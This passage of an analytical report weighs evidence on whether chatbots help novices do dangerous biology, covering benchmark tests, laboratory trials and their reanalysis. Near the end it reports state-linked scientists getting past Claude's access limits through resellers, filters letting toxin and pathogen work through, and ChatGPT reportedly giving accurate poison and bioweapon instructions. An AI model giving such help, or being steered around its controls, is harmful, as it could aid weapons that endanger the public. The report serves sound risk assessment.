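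All-or-nothing marking then magnifies the difference. Suppose a question has six statements, and a person judges each one correctly 60% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all six right is 4.7%. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time gets all six right 26% of the time. These figures are close to the VCT scores without and with chatbots, respectively. A person who is a third better at judging individual statements can therefore appear more than five times as accurate. People with chatbots also did better on Zhang and colleagues' partial-credit measure, so their advantage does not depend on all-or-nothing marking.

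The absolute gain of 22.6 percentage points is a safer figure to quote than the ratio, which is unstable when the control score is this low. Participants gave about 120 answers to VCT questions in total. If half came from the internet-only condition, 5.1% is about three correct answers. Two correct answers instead of three would have raised the ratio from about five to about eight but barely changed the absolute gain.

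Multiple-choice questions also suit models because they supply the correct statements, which a person planning real work has to produce. A small trial by Reflection AI shows how large this difference can be. Twenty people without a science education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam, and ten used another open model, Kimi K3. Both models score at least 50% on the text-only VCT, more than twice the experts' average, but 17 of the 20 plans scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total.

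Refusals may explain some of the zeros. On a separate test of high-risk biological requests, Beam refused about 65% and Kimi K3 no more than 36%. The trial also had no internet-only group. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but 20 people are too few to establish that, and one high score among ten could be a sign of a rare but serious risk. The trial does show that a model can outscore experts on the VCT while most novices who use it still fail to produce a usable plan.

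Neither study had participants do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial, using models from about the same period as those in the novice study, and found no gain on its main outcome.

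## Trials in a physical laboratory

Very few studies have tested in a laboratory whether a chatbot helps novices do the work and not only describe it. The two best-documented are a pilot with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory and a trial with 153 by Hong and colleagues. Both used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones.

### A pilot with ten people

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced in July 2024 that they would study AI in a working laboratory. They planned to start by testing whether AI could help someone with little skill in molecular biology do basic tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024). Romero-Severson, Harvey and two colleagues published the results in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025). Los Alamos funded the pilot and OpenAI supplied the models.

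The participants were Los Alamos employees who had never done wet-lab work. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet without AI and five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1. Each person tried to make harmless *E. coli* bacteria take up a gene and produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The work took three days, and participants had to pass each day's stage before starting the next. Anyone who failed could try a second time.

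| Outcome | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first day at the first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group did better in every row, but chance could easily produce differences this large. Four people finished at the first attempt. If ChatGPT had made no difference, there would still have been about a 26% chance that at least three of them were in the ChatGPT group. For each of the last two rows, the equivalent probability is 50%. With only five people in each group, a lead of fewer than four successes cannot reach statistical significance by this test.

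Expert help also made the two groups harder to compare. When participants got stuck, an expert helped them, for example with writing another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This probably raised success in both groups, so the internet group's three out of five is a poor estimate of how many novices could finish with only the internet. It also limited the advantage ChatGPT could show, because even a perfect score would have been only 1.67 times the internet group's.

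The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. In an early version, volunteers talked to ChatGPT by voice and video, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but some people said its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should record in detail how people use AI and where they go wrong, rather than rely on tests of statistical significance. Close observation can show that a chatbot misleads people about equipment, but not how many more novices would succeed because they had one, which is the question in dispute.

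Los Alamos National Laboratory says the pilot's findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills, but the paper says only that the results are consistent with uplift and that measuring it would take more participants. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the pilot interesting because most discussion of AI in biology still treats uplift as a benchmark score.

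### How the larger trial worked

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial that Hong and colleagues reported. It took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work.

Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. On a survey of laboratory experience that ran from 0 to 30, 84% scored 10 or less. Everyone received four hours of training in using LLMs before an independent statistician assigned them to a group, so any difference between the groups should come from access to chatbots, not the training. The groups were similar at the start, although 12 people in the chatbot group had a bachelor's degree, compared with three in the internet-only group. Any effect of this imbalance probably favoured the chatbot group.

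Hong and colleagues set five tasks:

- **Micropipetting**, a warm-up, tested whether participants could measure very small amounts of liquid accurately.
- **Cell culture** tested whether they could keep human cells alive and multiplying.
- **Molecular cloning** tested whether they could join pieces of DNA into a specified sequence.
- **Virus production** tested whether they could make a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself.
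- **RNA quantification** tested whether they could measure the amount of a particular genetic molecule in a sample.

The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, because together they stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task, an equipped laboratory and safety training, but no written procedures and no instruction in using the equipment. They had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

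The chatbot group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safety classifiers were off for all the models. GPT-5 was released with about two weeks left in the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the results mostly reflect models available by June 2025.

The scientists who assessed the participants' work did not know which group each person was in, though the participants inevitably did. People submitted samples under code names, and two couriers with no role in the assessment mixed the two groups' samples before handing them over. This blinding matters most because, after the sessions ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level. They did so because they had given participants too little DNA to reach the original mark reliably. They did not yet know who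 had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one group.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the study's three funders. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers publicly registered their main test before participants began, which made it harder to choose a more convenient measure later.

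### Results on the main outcome and the five tasks

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a risk ratio of 0.79. The chatbot group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher.

So few people finished that two more successes in the chatbot group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. The trial's designers had expected many more people to finish, so it had less statistical power than they planned. It still gives some evidence against a very large effect. If chatbots had enabled a third of novices to complete the core tasks, about 25 people in the chatbot group would have done so.

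| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With chatbots (77 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
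| All three core tasks | 5 (7%) | 4 (5%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The chatbot group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the three core tasks as a set. This is possible because completing the set required the same person to pass all three. Success on one task was not independent of success on another, although Active Site assumes it was when it explains the low completion rate by multiplying the chances of success at each task. If cloning and virus production had been unrelated, fewer than two people in the internet-only group would have been expected to pass both, but five did. In the chatbot group, about two were expected to pass both and four did. Some participants were good at laboratory work, and so few people completed the set that the result depended heavily on which group those participants were in.

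The virus production results also need careful interpretation, because only people who had passed cell culture could attempt the task, and more of the chatbot group had passed. Of those who qualified, 14 of 53 people with chatbots succeeded, compared with 9 of 42 without. That is a ratio of 1.23 instead of 1.54, so part of the chatbot group's lead in virus production came from its lead in cell culture. The RNA task opened only in the 23rd session, which left everyone less time for it.

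### Cell culture

Cell culture gave the clearest sign of a benefit. The gap between 68.8% with chatbots and 55.3% without fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only whether chatbots helped. A two-sided test, which also checks whether they hindered, would give a p-value of roughly 0.1. The researchers had registered the one-sided test in advance, so they did not choose it to suit the data. But it was a poor fit for this dispute, because some sceptics expect a chatbot's errors to leave novices worse off.

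Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with chatbots succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Excluding people who stopped coming is reasonable for estimating what a persistent user would gain, but it weakens the comparison because random assignment balances only the groups that start a trial. If using chatbots had led weaker participants to quit, the success rate of the remaining chatbot group would be inflated. There is little sign of this, since 13 people with chatbots and 12 without attended fewer than 35 sessions, and two of them from each group had succeeded at cell culture.

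The significant result was also one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes. They argue that each task involves a different skill, so a correction would be too strict. The result would not have been significant under the Bonferroni correction that OpenAI applied to its 2024 study, which would have set the threshold at 0.0125.

The difference in speed is evidence that the benefit was real. People with chatbots succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 11 days), counting anyone who never succeeded as having taken the whole study. Half of the chatbot group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet-only group by day 45. Among participants who succeeded, the median number of attempts was three with chatbots and four without. For micropipetting, which is mostly manual skill, the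 medians were five and eight.

These results suggest that chatbots can help with some practical work, at least by saving time and reducing failed attempts. They fit poorly with the strictest view of tacit knowledge, which holds that text contributes almost nothing to skill. However, the internet-only group also did better than that view would predict. More than half of its members learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher or a chatbot, though the researchers had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

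A score 15 points (one standard deviation) higher on a nonverbal reasoning test was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture. Access to a chatbot was associated with about 1.8 times the odds. The comparison gives only a rough sense of the size of the effect, because only the 127 people still available at the end took the reasoning test.

### Progress short of completion

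Because pass-or-fail results don't show how far people got, Hong and colleagues also compared how many reached an intermediate milestone, which they had registered in advance for each task. Among the four main tasks, a larger share of people with chatbots than without reached the milestone in cell culture (75% against 65%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA quantification (18% against 9%). In virus production, both rates were 13%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

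They then divided the same four tasks into 22 steps, counting beginning a task as its first step. The chatbot group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them and fell behind only at the last step of cloning. Active Site reports 16 of 17 in its summary, probably because it counts only the three core tasks, which contain 17 steps.

A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than a lead in 21 of 22 separate tests, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four. A few extra people who start a task can therefore put their group ahead at every step. In a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that chatbots helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

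Even if that progress is real, its importance depends on whether the people who had got further by the last session would have finished with more time. If another month might have been enough, the trial may underestimate the benefit. But they might also have stayed stuck at the hardest step, as the cloning results suggest. More people with chatbots reached the later steps of cloning, but slightly fewer finished it.

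### The pooled estimate

Each of the five tasks gave too little information for a firm answer, so Hong and colleagues analysed them together using a method called partial pooling. This method allows chatbots to help more with some tasks than others, which simply adding up all the successes would not. It also uses what the tasks have in common, which analysing each task alone would ignore. The statistical model calculates a person's chance of success from how hard the task is, how skilled the person is, and how much a chatbot helps with that task. It assumes that the chatbot's effects on different tasks vary around a common average.

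A simplified version of the calculation shows how this works:

estimate for a task = w × (the task's own result) + (1 − w) × (the average across tasks)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ (tau) is how much the true effects vary between tasks, and σ (sigma) is the uncertainty in a task's own result. If the two are equal, w is one half, and the task's own result counts as much as the average. If σ is twice as large as τ, w falls to one fifth, and the estimate moves most of the way towards the average. Tasks with few successes have a large σ, so their estimates depend most on the results of the other tasks.

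This borrowing raised the risk ratio for the three core tasks together from a raw 0.79 to an estimated 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical new task of the same kind, the estimated ratio was 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. These ranges are 95% credible intervals, so each has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and its starting assumptions are right.

The interval around the ratio of 1.42 includes a drop of about a quarter in a novice's chance of success, no effect, and a doubling. Under the model, the probability of any benefit was 85.5%. Applied to the internet-only group's 6.6% success rate, the estimate for the core tasks implies a rate of about 8.7% with chatbots, with a plausible range of 4.6% to 15.5%.

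Hong and colleagues chose the analysis that produced the 1.42 after seeing how few participants had finished, so it carries less weight than a test registered in advance. There are many reasonable ways to analyse a data set, and some will show a benefit by luck. Someone who picks a method after seeing the data can choose one of these without intending to. The researchers label the analysis as post hoc and published their code. They also tried four versions of the model. The choice of version made little difference to the pooled estimate but changed the estimates for individual tasks, and all four versions depend on the decision to pool.

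Pooling also assumes that easy tasks are informative about hard ones. Across both groups, 122 people passed micropipetting and 95 passed cell culture, but only nine completed the core tasks. Much of the information in the model therefore comes from the two tasks novices found easiest. If chatbots help with those and mislead people about cloning, the average will overstate how much they help with any project that depends on cloning. Five tasks are also very few for judging how much the effect varies between tasks.

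The pooled estimate is most useful as an upper limit. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices were about three and a half times as accurate on written biology questions with chatbots as without them. Under Hong and colleagues' statistical model, chatbots from the same period are unlikely to have had an effect that large on a typical laboratory task among people who had eight weeks to practise.

### What the trial left out

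Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory, equipment and materials. Someone working alone would have to obtain all of these, and the trial did not test whether a chatbot helps with that. The share of participants who completed the three core tasks, 5% to 7%, is therefore not an estimate of how many novices could make a virus.

Participants also did the exercises separately. The researchers supplied the DNA for virus production, so nobody had to use what they had made in the cloning task, and the cloning was simpler than it usually is in practice. In a real project, a small flaw in one step can ruin a later one, and the person then has to find the cause. A chatbot might be especially useful for that, or it might mislead a novice about what went wrong. The trial can't show which is more likely.

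Nobody in either group could ask another person for help. The researchers blocked email and messaging, let participants read forums but not post on them, and told them not to study outside the sessions. These conditions fit an isolated person who wants to avoid attention better than an ordinary student, who could ask a colleague or post on a forum. If the internet-only group had been allowed to ask for help, it would probably have done better, and any advantage from chatbots would have been smaller.

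The trial included no experienced biologists, although several experts in the earlier sections worry more about skilled users than about novices. No comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists appears to be public. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial who works at METR, writes that such a trial would be much harder to run because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

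Righetti also warns that a trial measures a model's abilities and people's skill at using it at the same time. Zhang and colleagues' written tests have the same problem. Hong and colleagues expect both the abilities and the skill to change, and say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

### Other laboratory evidence and newer models

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more worrying results from its internal studies in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and described in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI said that novices could complete difficult laboratory work with the help of an LLM, and that models were significantly more useful than PhD-level experts for troubleshooting. It also found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable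 procedure for recreating a virus with an AI model as with only the internet.

The fivefold figure concerns written procedures, so it belongs with the gains that other researchers have found on written tasks, even though Transformer says that AISI tested the capability in a real laboratory. The statement that novices can succeed is about laboratory work, but it includes no success rate for people without a chatbot. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 42 people succeeded at cell culture with only the internet. Someone reporting on them alone could have written that novices can succeed at a hard laboratory task when given access to a search engine. Hong and colleagues cite the AISI report among earlier laboratory studies, which they describe as rare and as either short or limited to ten people or fewer.

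As of early October 2026, no public laboratory trial appears to have tested models released that year. Four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running, according to METR, and laboratory studies take far longer than companies usually allow between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using it to check the quicker tests that companies apply to each model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, mostly in fixed costs, so adding another model would be fairly cheap once participants are in place. Newer models score higher than o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test. However, the models in the 2025 trial had already beaten most virologists on that test, and few of the novices who used them completed the core tasks.

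## What the trial transcripts show about why chatbots helped so little

Hong and colleagues kept chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks from their trial, among other records, and these can help explain why chatbots did so little for the novices.

There are four main explanations. Novices may have lacked the manual skill to carry out good instructions, or the models may have given them bad ones. Novices may also have asked questions too poor to get useful answers from models that could have helped them. Or the chatbots may have helped, but the sample was so small that chance hid the effect.

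The explanations have different implications for later models. A lack of manual skill could remain a problem however much biology a chatbot knows. A better model would give fewer wrong answers, though, and might still answer a poor question well. If the chatbots did help and the trial missed it by chance, the benefit already existed in 2025.

| Explanation | What the records should contain if it is right |
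|---|---|
| Missing hand skills | Sound plans in the notebooks, followed by failures at the bench |
| Wrong answers | Clear questions, wrong replies, and participants who acted on them |
| Poor questions | Vague requests, and better replies when someone supplies the missing details |
| Chance | Results that change if one or two people do better or worse |

A real record can contain both a poor question and a wrong answer, as when someone asks which pieces of DNA to use without giving the chatbot the sequences and gets a confident but wrong reply.

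Chance is the easiest of the four to quantify. Hong and colleagues calculate that if chatbots had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, their trial would have had only a 36% probability of detecting the effect. If chatbots had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the probability would have been 73%. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit on its main outcome. The transcripts and notebooks can also explain why particular participants went wrong, which chance cannot.

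### How participants used the chatbots

On the whole, people in the chatbot group did use the chatbots, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. They spent more time with chatbots than on any single website, and they searched the web less than the internet-only group did. Some barely used the chatbots, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate.

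In exit surveys, both groups named YouTube most often as a helpful resource, which fits the explanation about hand skills. The ranking slightly understates how helpful participants found chatbots, because it counts each chatbot separately and participants could split their votes among products from three companies. The survey result also shows that the internet-only group already had a large library of demonstrations, so a chatbot had to add something beyond those to give the other group an advantage.

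Participants could show a chatbot photographs of their lab work, but 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image. The true share may be lower, because the count excluded images uploaded to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of the group's tokens. People who uploaded more images did no better at cell culture.

Heavier use of chatbots did not clearly predict success at cell culture either. Each standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit or some harm. The trial randomly assigned access to a chatbot, not how much participants used it, so people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

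Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience with LLMs helped participants get more out of them in cell culture. In the chatbot group, greater experience went with slightly lower odds of success (odds ratio 0.78, interval 0.46 to 1.31). This is only weak evidence that poor questions weren't the main problem, because participants rated their own experience and everyone had taken a four-hour course on writing prompts and handling false answers. The researchers still suspect that using a chatbot well in a laboratory takes more skill than the course taught.

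Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with chatbots came to think them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the chatbots' limitations rather than the difficulty of the work. But participants could not know how they would have done in the other group. The chatbot group was faster at cell culture, so its disappointment does not prove that the chatbots were useless.

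The results across tasks suggest that a lack of hand skills was not the only obstacle. If it were, chatbots should have helped most with tasks that were mainly reading and planning, and least with manual ones. Yet the clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, which depends heavily on technique. In molecular cloning, which includes a stage of pure planning on a computer, the chatbot group's success rate was slightly lower than the internet-only group's, at 16% against 18%. That difference was only two people, so it does not show that chatbots made people less successful, but the expected advantage did not appear.

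The transcripts suggest that the chatbots helped so little because they often gave wrong answers. According to Hong and colleagues, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The chatbot group first requested cloning materials sooner than the internet-only group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

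### Wrong choices in the notebooks

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis that quantifies these errors. They reconstructed what participants had done and when, and read their conversations with the models. They began with the planning stage of cloning, in which each participant had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. They started there because the rest of the task depended on this choice, they expected a model with enough information to get it right, and they could check what participants had used against their notebooks.

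In the original figures, 60 of the 77 people in the chatbot group requested materials, 56 of those 60 requested the correct ones, and 12 completed the task. If those figures are right, 44 people had the right materials and still failed, which would be strong evidence that novices lacked the skill to do the work.

However, a request counted as correct if it included the right pieces, even if it also included wrong ones, and many participants had hedged by asking for several. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked what each person used in their last attempt. They found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method.

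| How far people in the chatbot group got in cloning | People | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 22% |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 | 35% |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 | 5% |
| Used the right pieces and method but did not succeed | 17 | 22% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 16% |

Only 29 people made a last attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The success rate among the 56 people in the original count was 21%. Nearly half of the 65 people who failed had a plan that would have failed regardless of their manual skill.

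The recoding corrects an interpretation of the data more than an error in it. Hong and colleagues had accurately labelled the step as requesting the correct materials, and had already reported that the models often recommended wrong ones. The new figures show how many people went on to do lab work with the wrong materials.

Rodriguez and colleagues found in the conversations that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Novices had little chance of catching it, even after a failed attempt. The notebooks alone couldn't show that a chatbot had recommended a wrong choice, because the participant could have misread or ignored good advice.

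### Whether better advice would have been enough

The 41% is an upper estimate of how novices would do with a sound plan, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. The 29 people who reached that point were not a random sample of the group. They may have been more careful, asked better questions or understood more biology, which would also have helped them in the lab. With only 29 people, a 95% confidence interval around the 41% also runs from roughly 26% to 59%.

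If the 31 people with an unworkable plan had received a correct one and then succeeded as often as the 29, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task, or 32%. If they had succeeded half as often, about 18 would have completed it, or 24%. Both figures are higher than the internet-only group's 18%, though the smaller lead would have been well within the range of chance.

Coding people by their last attempt may also exaggerate the role of bad plans. A participant might have chosen correctly at first, failed through poor technique, and then switched to the wrong pieces to try to fix the problem. The recoding would count that person's failure as a planning error. It could also miss a planning error if someone spent seven weeks on a bad plan and found the right one too late to finish.

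Even with the right pieces and method, 17 of the 29 failed. Some may have run out of time or had bad advice about a later step, but a lack of hands-on skill is an obvious possible cause. The reanalysis reduces the number of failures that a lack of skill could explain, but many remain.

A larger gap is that these figures cover only the chatbot group. Explaining the lack of clear uplift requires the same recoding for the internet-only group, in which 14 people succeeded at cloning. The table shows what three possible results would mean, using invented numbers in its first column.

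| Internet-only participants with a workable plan | Share of them who succeeded | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | Chatbots improved planning, but their users did worse at the bench |
| 29 | 48% | Chatbots left planning about as good as it was without them |
| 40 | 35% | Chatbots misled people who would have planned better without them |

In the middle case, wrong answers would still partly explain the result, because correct ones could have put the chatbot group ahead. But the wrong answers would not have put it behind the other group. The two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, which seems to favour this case, but that measure turned out to be misleading for the chatbot group.

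Cloning was also only one of the three core tasks. Of the 53 people in the chatbot group who qualified to attempt virus production, 39 did not succeed, and mistakes in cloning could not have caused those failures. Even if everyone in the group had completed the cloning task and nothing else had changed, only 14 people would have finished all three core tasks, instead of four. That would have been 18% of the group, nearly three times the internet-only rate and enough to change the trial's main finding, but most of the group would still not have finished all three.

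### The same questions and newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found. The mid-2025 models were also much worse than the 2026 models at handling badly worded prompts. The researchers conclude that future trials with more advanced models could show greater uplift.

Other evidence suggests that the models have improved. In May, Torres told Hindustan Times that newer models seemed less likely than those in his trial to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. Many other benchmark tasks are no longer useful for measuring models' progress.

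The result on badly worded prompts may matter most for novices, who often don't know which details an expert would include. It also makes it harder to separate wrong answers from poor questions when explaining why chatbots helped so little. If a 2026 model can answer a vague question that a 2025 model could not, the vagueness was a problem only in combination with the weaker model. Better models could then help novices more even if the novices get no better at asking questions.

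But a better answer to a saved question does not show that the participant would have completed the experiment. The question came from a conversation with an older model, and a different reply would have led the participant to ask something else next. The participant would also have had to believe the new reply, follow it and do the laboratory work, where most people with a workable plan still failed. The planning stage favoured LLMs, because Rodriguez and colleagues chose tasks that needed no hands-on work and that they expected LLMs to be good at. Progress in planning is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can help someone notice that their cells look unhealthy.

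### The stake of the researchers

SecureBio has a stake in this dispute. It created the Virology Capabilities Test, and Scale Labs names it as a partner in the study that found large gains for novices on computer-based tasks. A month before the reanalysis, SecureBio scientists also used their scale of laboratory skills to argue that people overrate the tacit knowledge barrier. Evidence that wrong advice held novices back supports that argument and helps explain why high test scores did not lead to success in the laboratory. RAND's publications are more mixed, and include both the 2024 study that found no gain from chatbots and Brent and McKelvey's paper, which argues that safety assessments underestimate the risk.

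In their paper on the original trial, Hong and colleagues thank two co-authors of the reanalysis, Jon Sanders for helping with the trial's design and operations and Nelly Mak for commenting on the manuscript. These connections probably helped the reanalysis team understand the records, but they also mean that the reanalysis is not fully independent.

This could affect the decisions around the count, such as which part of the trial to examine first and how to classify an unclear entry, but it doesn't change what participants wrote in their notebooks. Researchers with no stake in the result could check those decisions by coding the notebooks from both groups without knowing who had used a chatbot.

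Hong and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the reanalysis. They would probably accept much of it, since they attribute part of the result to incorrect sequences and materials in their own paper. They also argue that their trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve. As of May, Torres's group had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

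## Real users and real crimes

AI companies, journalists and police provide the evidence about who asks chatbots for dangerous help in real life and what those people do next. The companies can read many of their users' conversations.

### Five biology cases at Anthropic

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026), Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The report covers accounts the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic said it knew of no other private company that had published evidence of this kind.

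The users in all five cases were working scientists, not novices trying to make a known weapon. Several had links to state-backed research. They got around Anthropic's limits on where people may use Claude, some by going through resellers.

| Research | What Claude did | What the safety filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more harmful, at a military institute | Refused to help with a grant application, but later edited research documents | Blocked the application, not the later editing |
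| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing for several weeks | Confined the work to two weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| A collection of venom molecules, with new medicines as the stated aim | Helped build the collection and a program to optimise the molecules | Let most of it through |
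| Redesigning several toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes | Helped with the design work and progress reports | Let most of it through |

In most of these cases, Claude helped until Anthropic found the accounts and banned them, although headlines said the company had "blocked" the misuse. Anthropic says it designed the filters to keep novices from making known weapons, so they were not meant to stop specialists working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

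The bans had a limited effect in the chikungunya case. The operator of the reseller platform was back within days, and the platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not say which model that was or whether the model answered. For a user like this, the alternative to Claude is another chatbot, so Claude may add little danger even if chatbots in general add a great deal.

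### What the users intended

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It was suspicious of the chikungunya work because of the research and the military institute together. In other cases it cites hidden identities, and in one, a researcher who asked Claude to keep descriptions of toxins vague in reports to a national programme. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised".

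Two former US officials who read the findings before publication drew more alarming conclusions than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, considered them real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

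Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Armed forces also fund research on infectious diseases to protect their troops. He accepted that hiding one's identity can be a sign of a weapons programme, but said scientists may equally do it to get the best tools for their careers. To judge a project, he would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. A second expert, who asked not to be named, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the help that American and European colleagues already get.

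Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better than Weber's. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could endanger them, so outsiders cannot make the checks Koblentz describes. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some researchers in these countries are evidently willing to break Anthropic's rules for ordinary work, so breaking the rules is weak evidence of weapons work.

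Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The National (2026) quotes a user of the social network X who complained that the media repeat claims from Anthropic that nobody can verify. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. A firm in that position gains from appearing powerful and vigilant. But Anthropic also published failures of its own filters and bans, which does little to improve its image.

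### What the five cases say about uplift

Anthropic estimates uplift in only one of the biology cases, the bird flu research, and judges it limited. It describes Claude's help as mainly clerical, but the tasks it lists include coming up with and designing studies. Anthropic based the estimate on reading thousands of messages and on its knowledge of the two older models involved. It had no record of how the researcher worked without Claude.

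The orthopoxvirus application is the clearest evidence that a chatbot can save time. The full application, with a hypothesis, an experimental design and a statistical plan, took an hour, and a specialist with a search engine would almost certainly have needed longer. But the specialist could presumably have written it, and an application is a request for money to begin laboratory work. Anthropic concludes that the cases are evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of state-linked researchers routinely evading its controls.

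### The Wall Street Journal's investigation of ChatGPT

The Wall Street Journal investigated requests that were much more openly about causing harm. On 25 July 2026, it reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The requests came after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in the summer of 2025. Most were about poisons, according to OpenAI figures cited in Antena 3's Romanian account of the investigation, *Chatboții AI știu să creeze arme biologice letale și-i învață pe oameni*.

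Experts in biology and terrorism reviewed conversations and found some answers lethally accurate, according to Herald Corp. Some were also reportedly simple enough for someone with high-school biology to follow. Herald Corp attributes that judgement to the experts, but Antena 3 and The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* attribute it to OpenAI employees.

Whoever made the judgement based it on reading the answers. Nobody tested what high-school students could do with them. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial that same summer, the chatbots' advice on cloning was often wrong. This is compatible with the judgement, because the reviewers called only some of the answers accurate.

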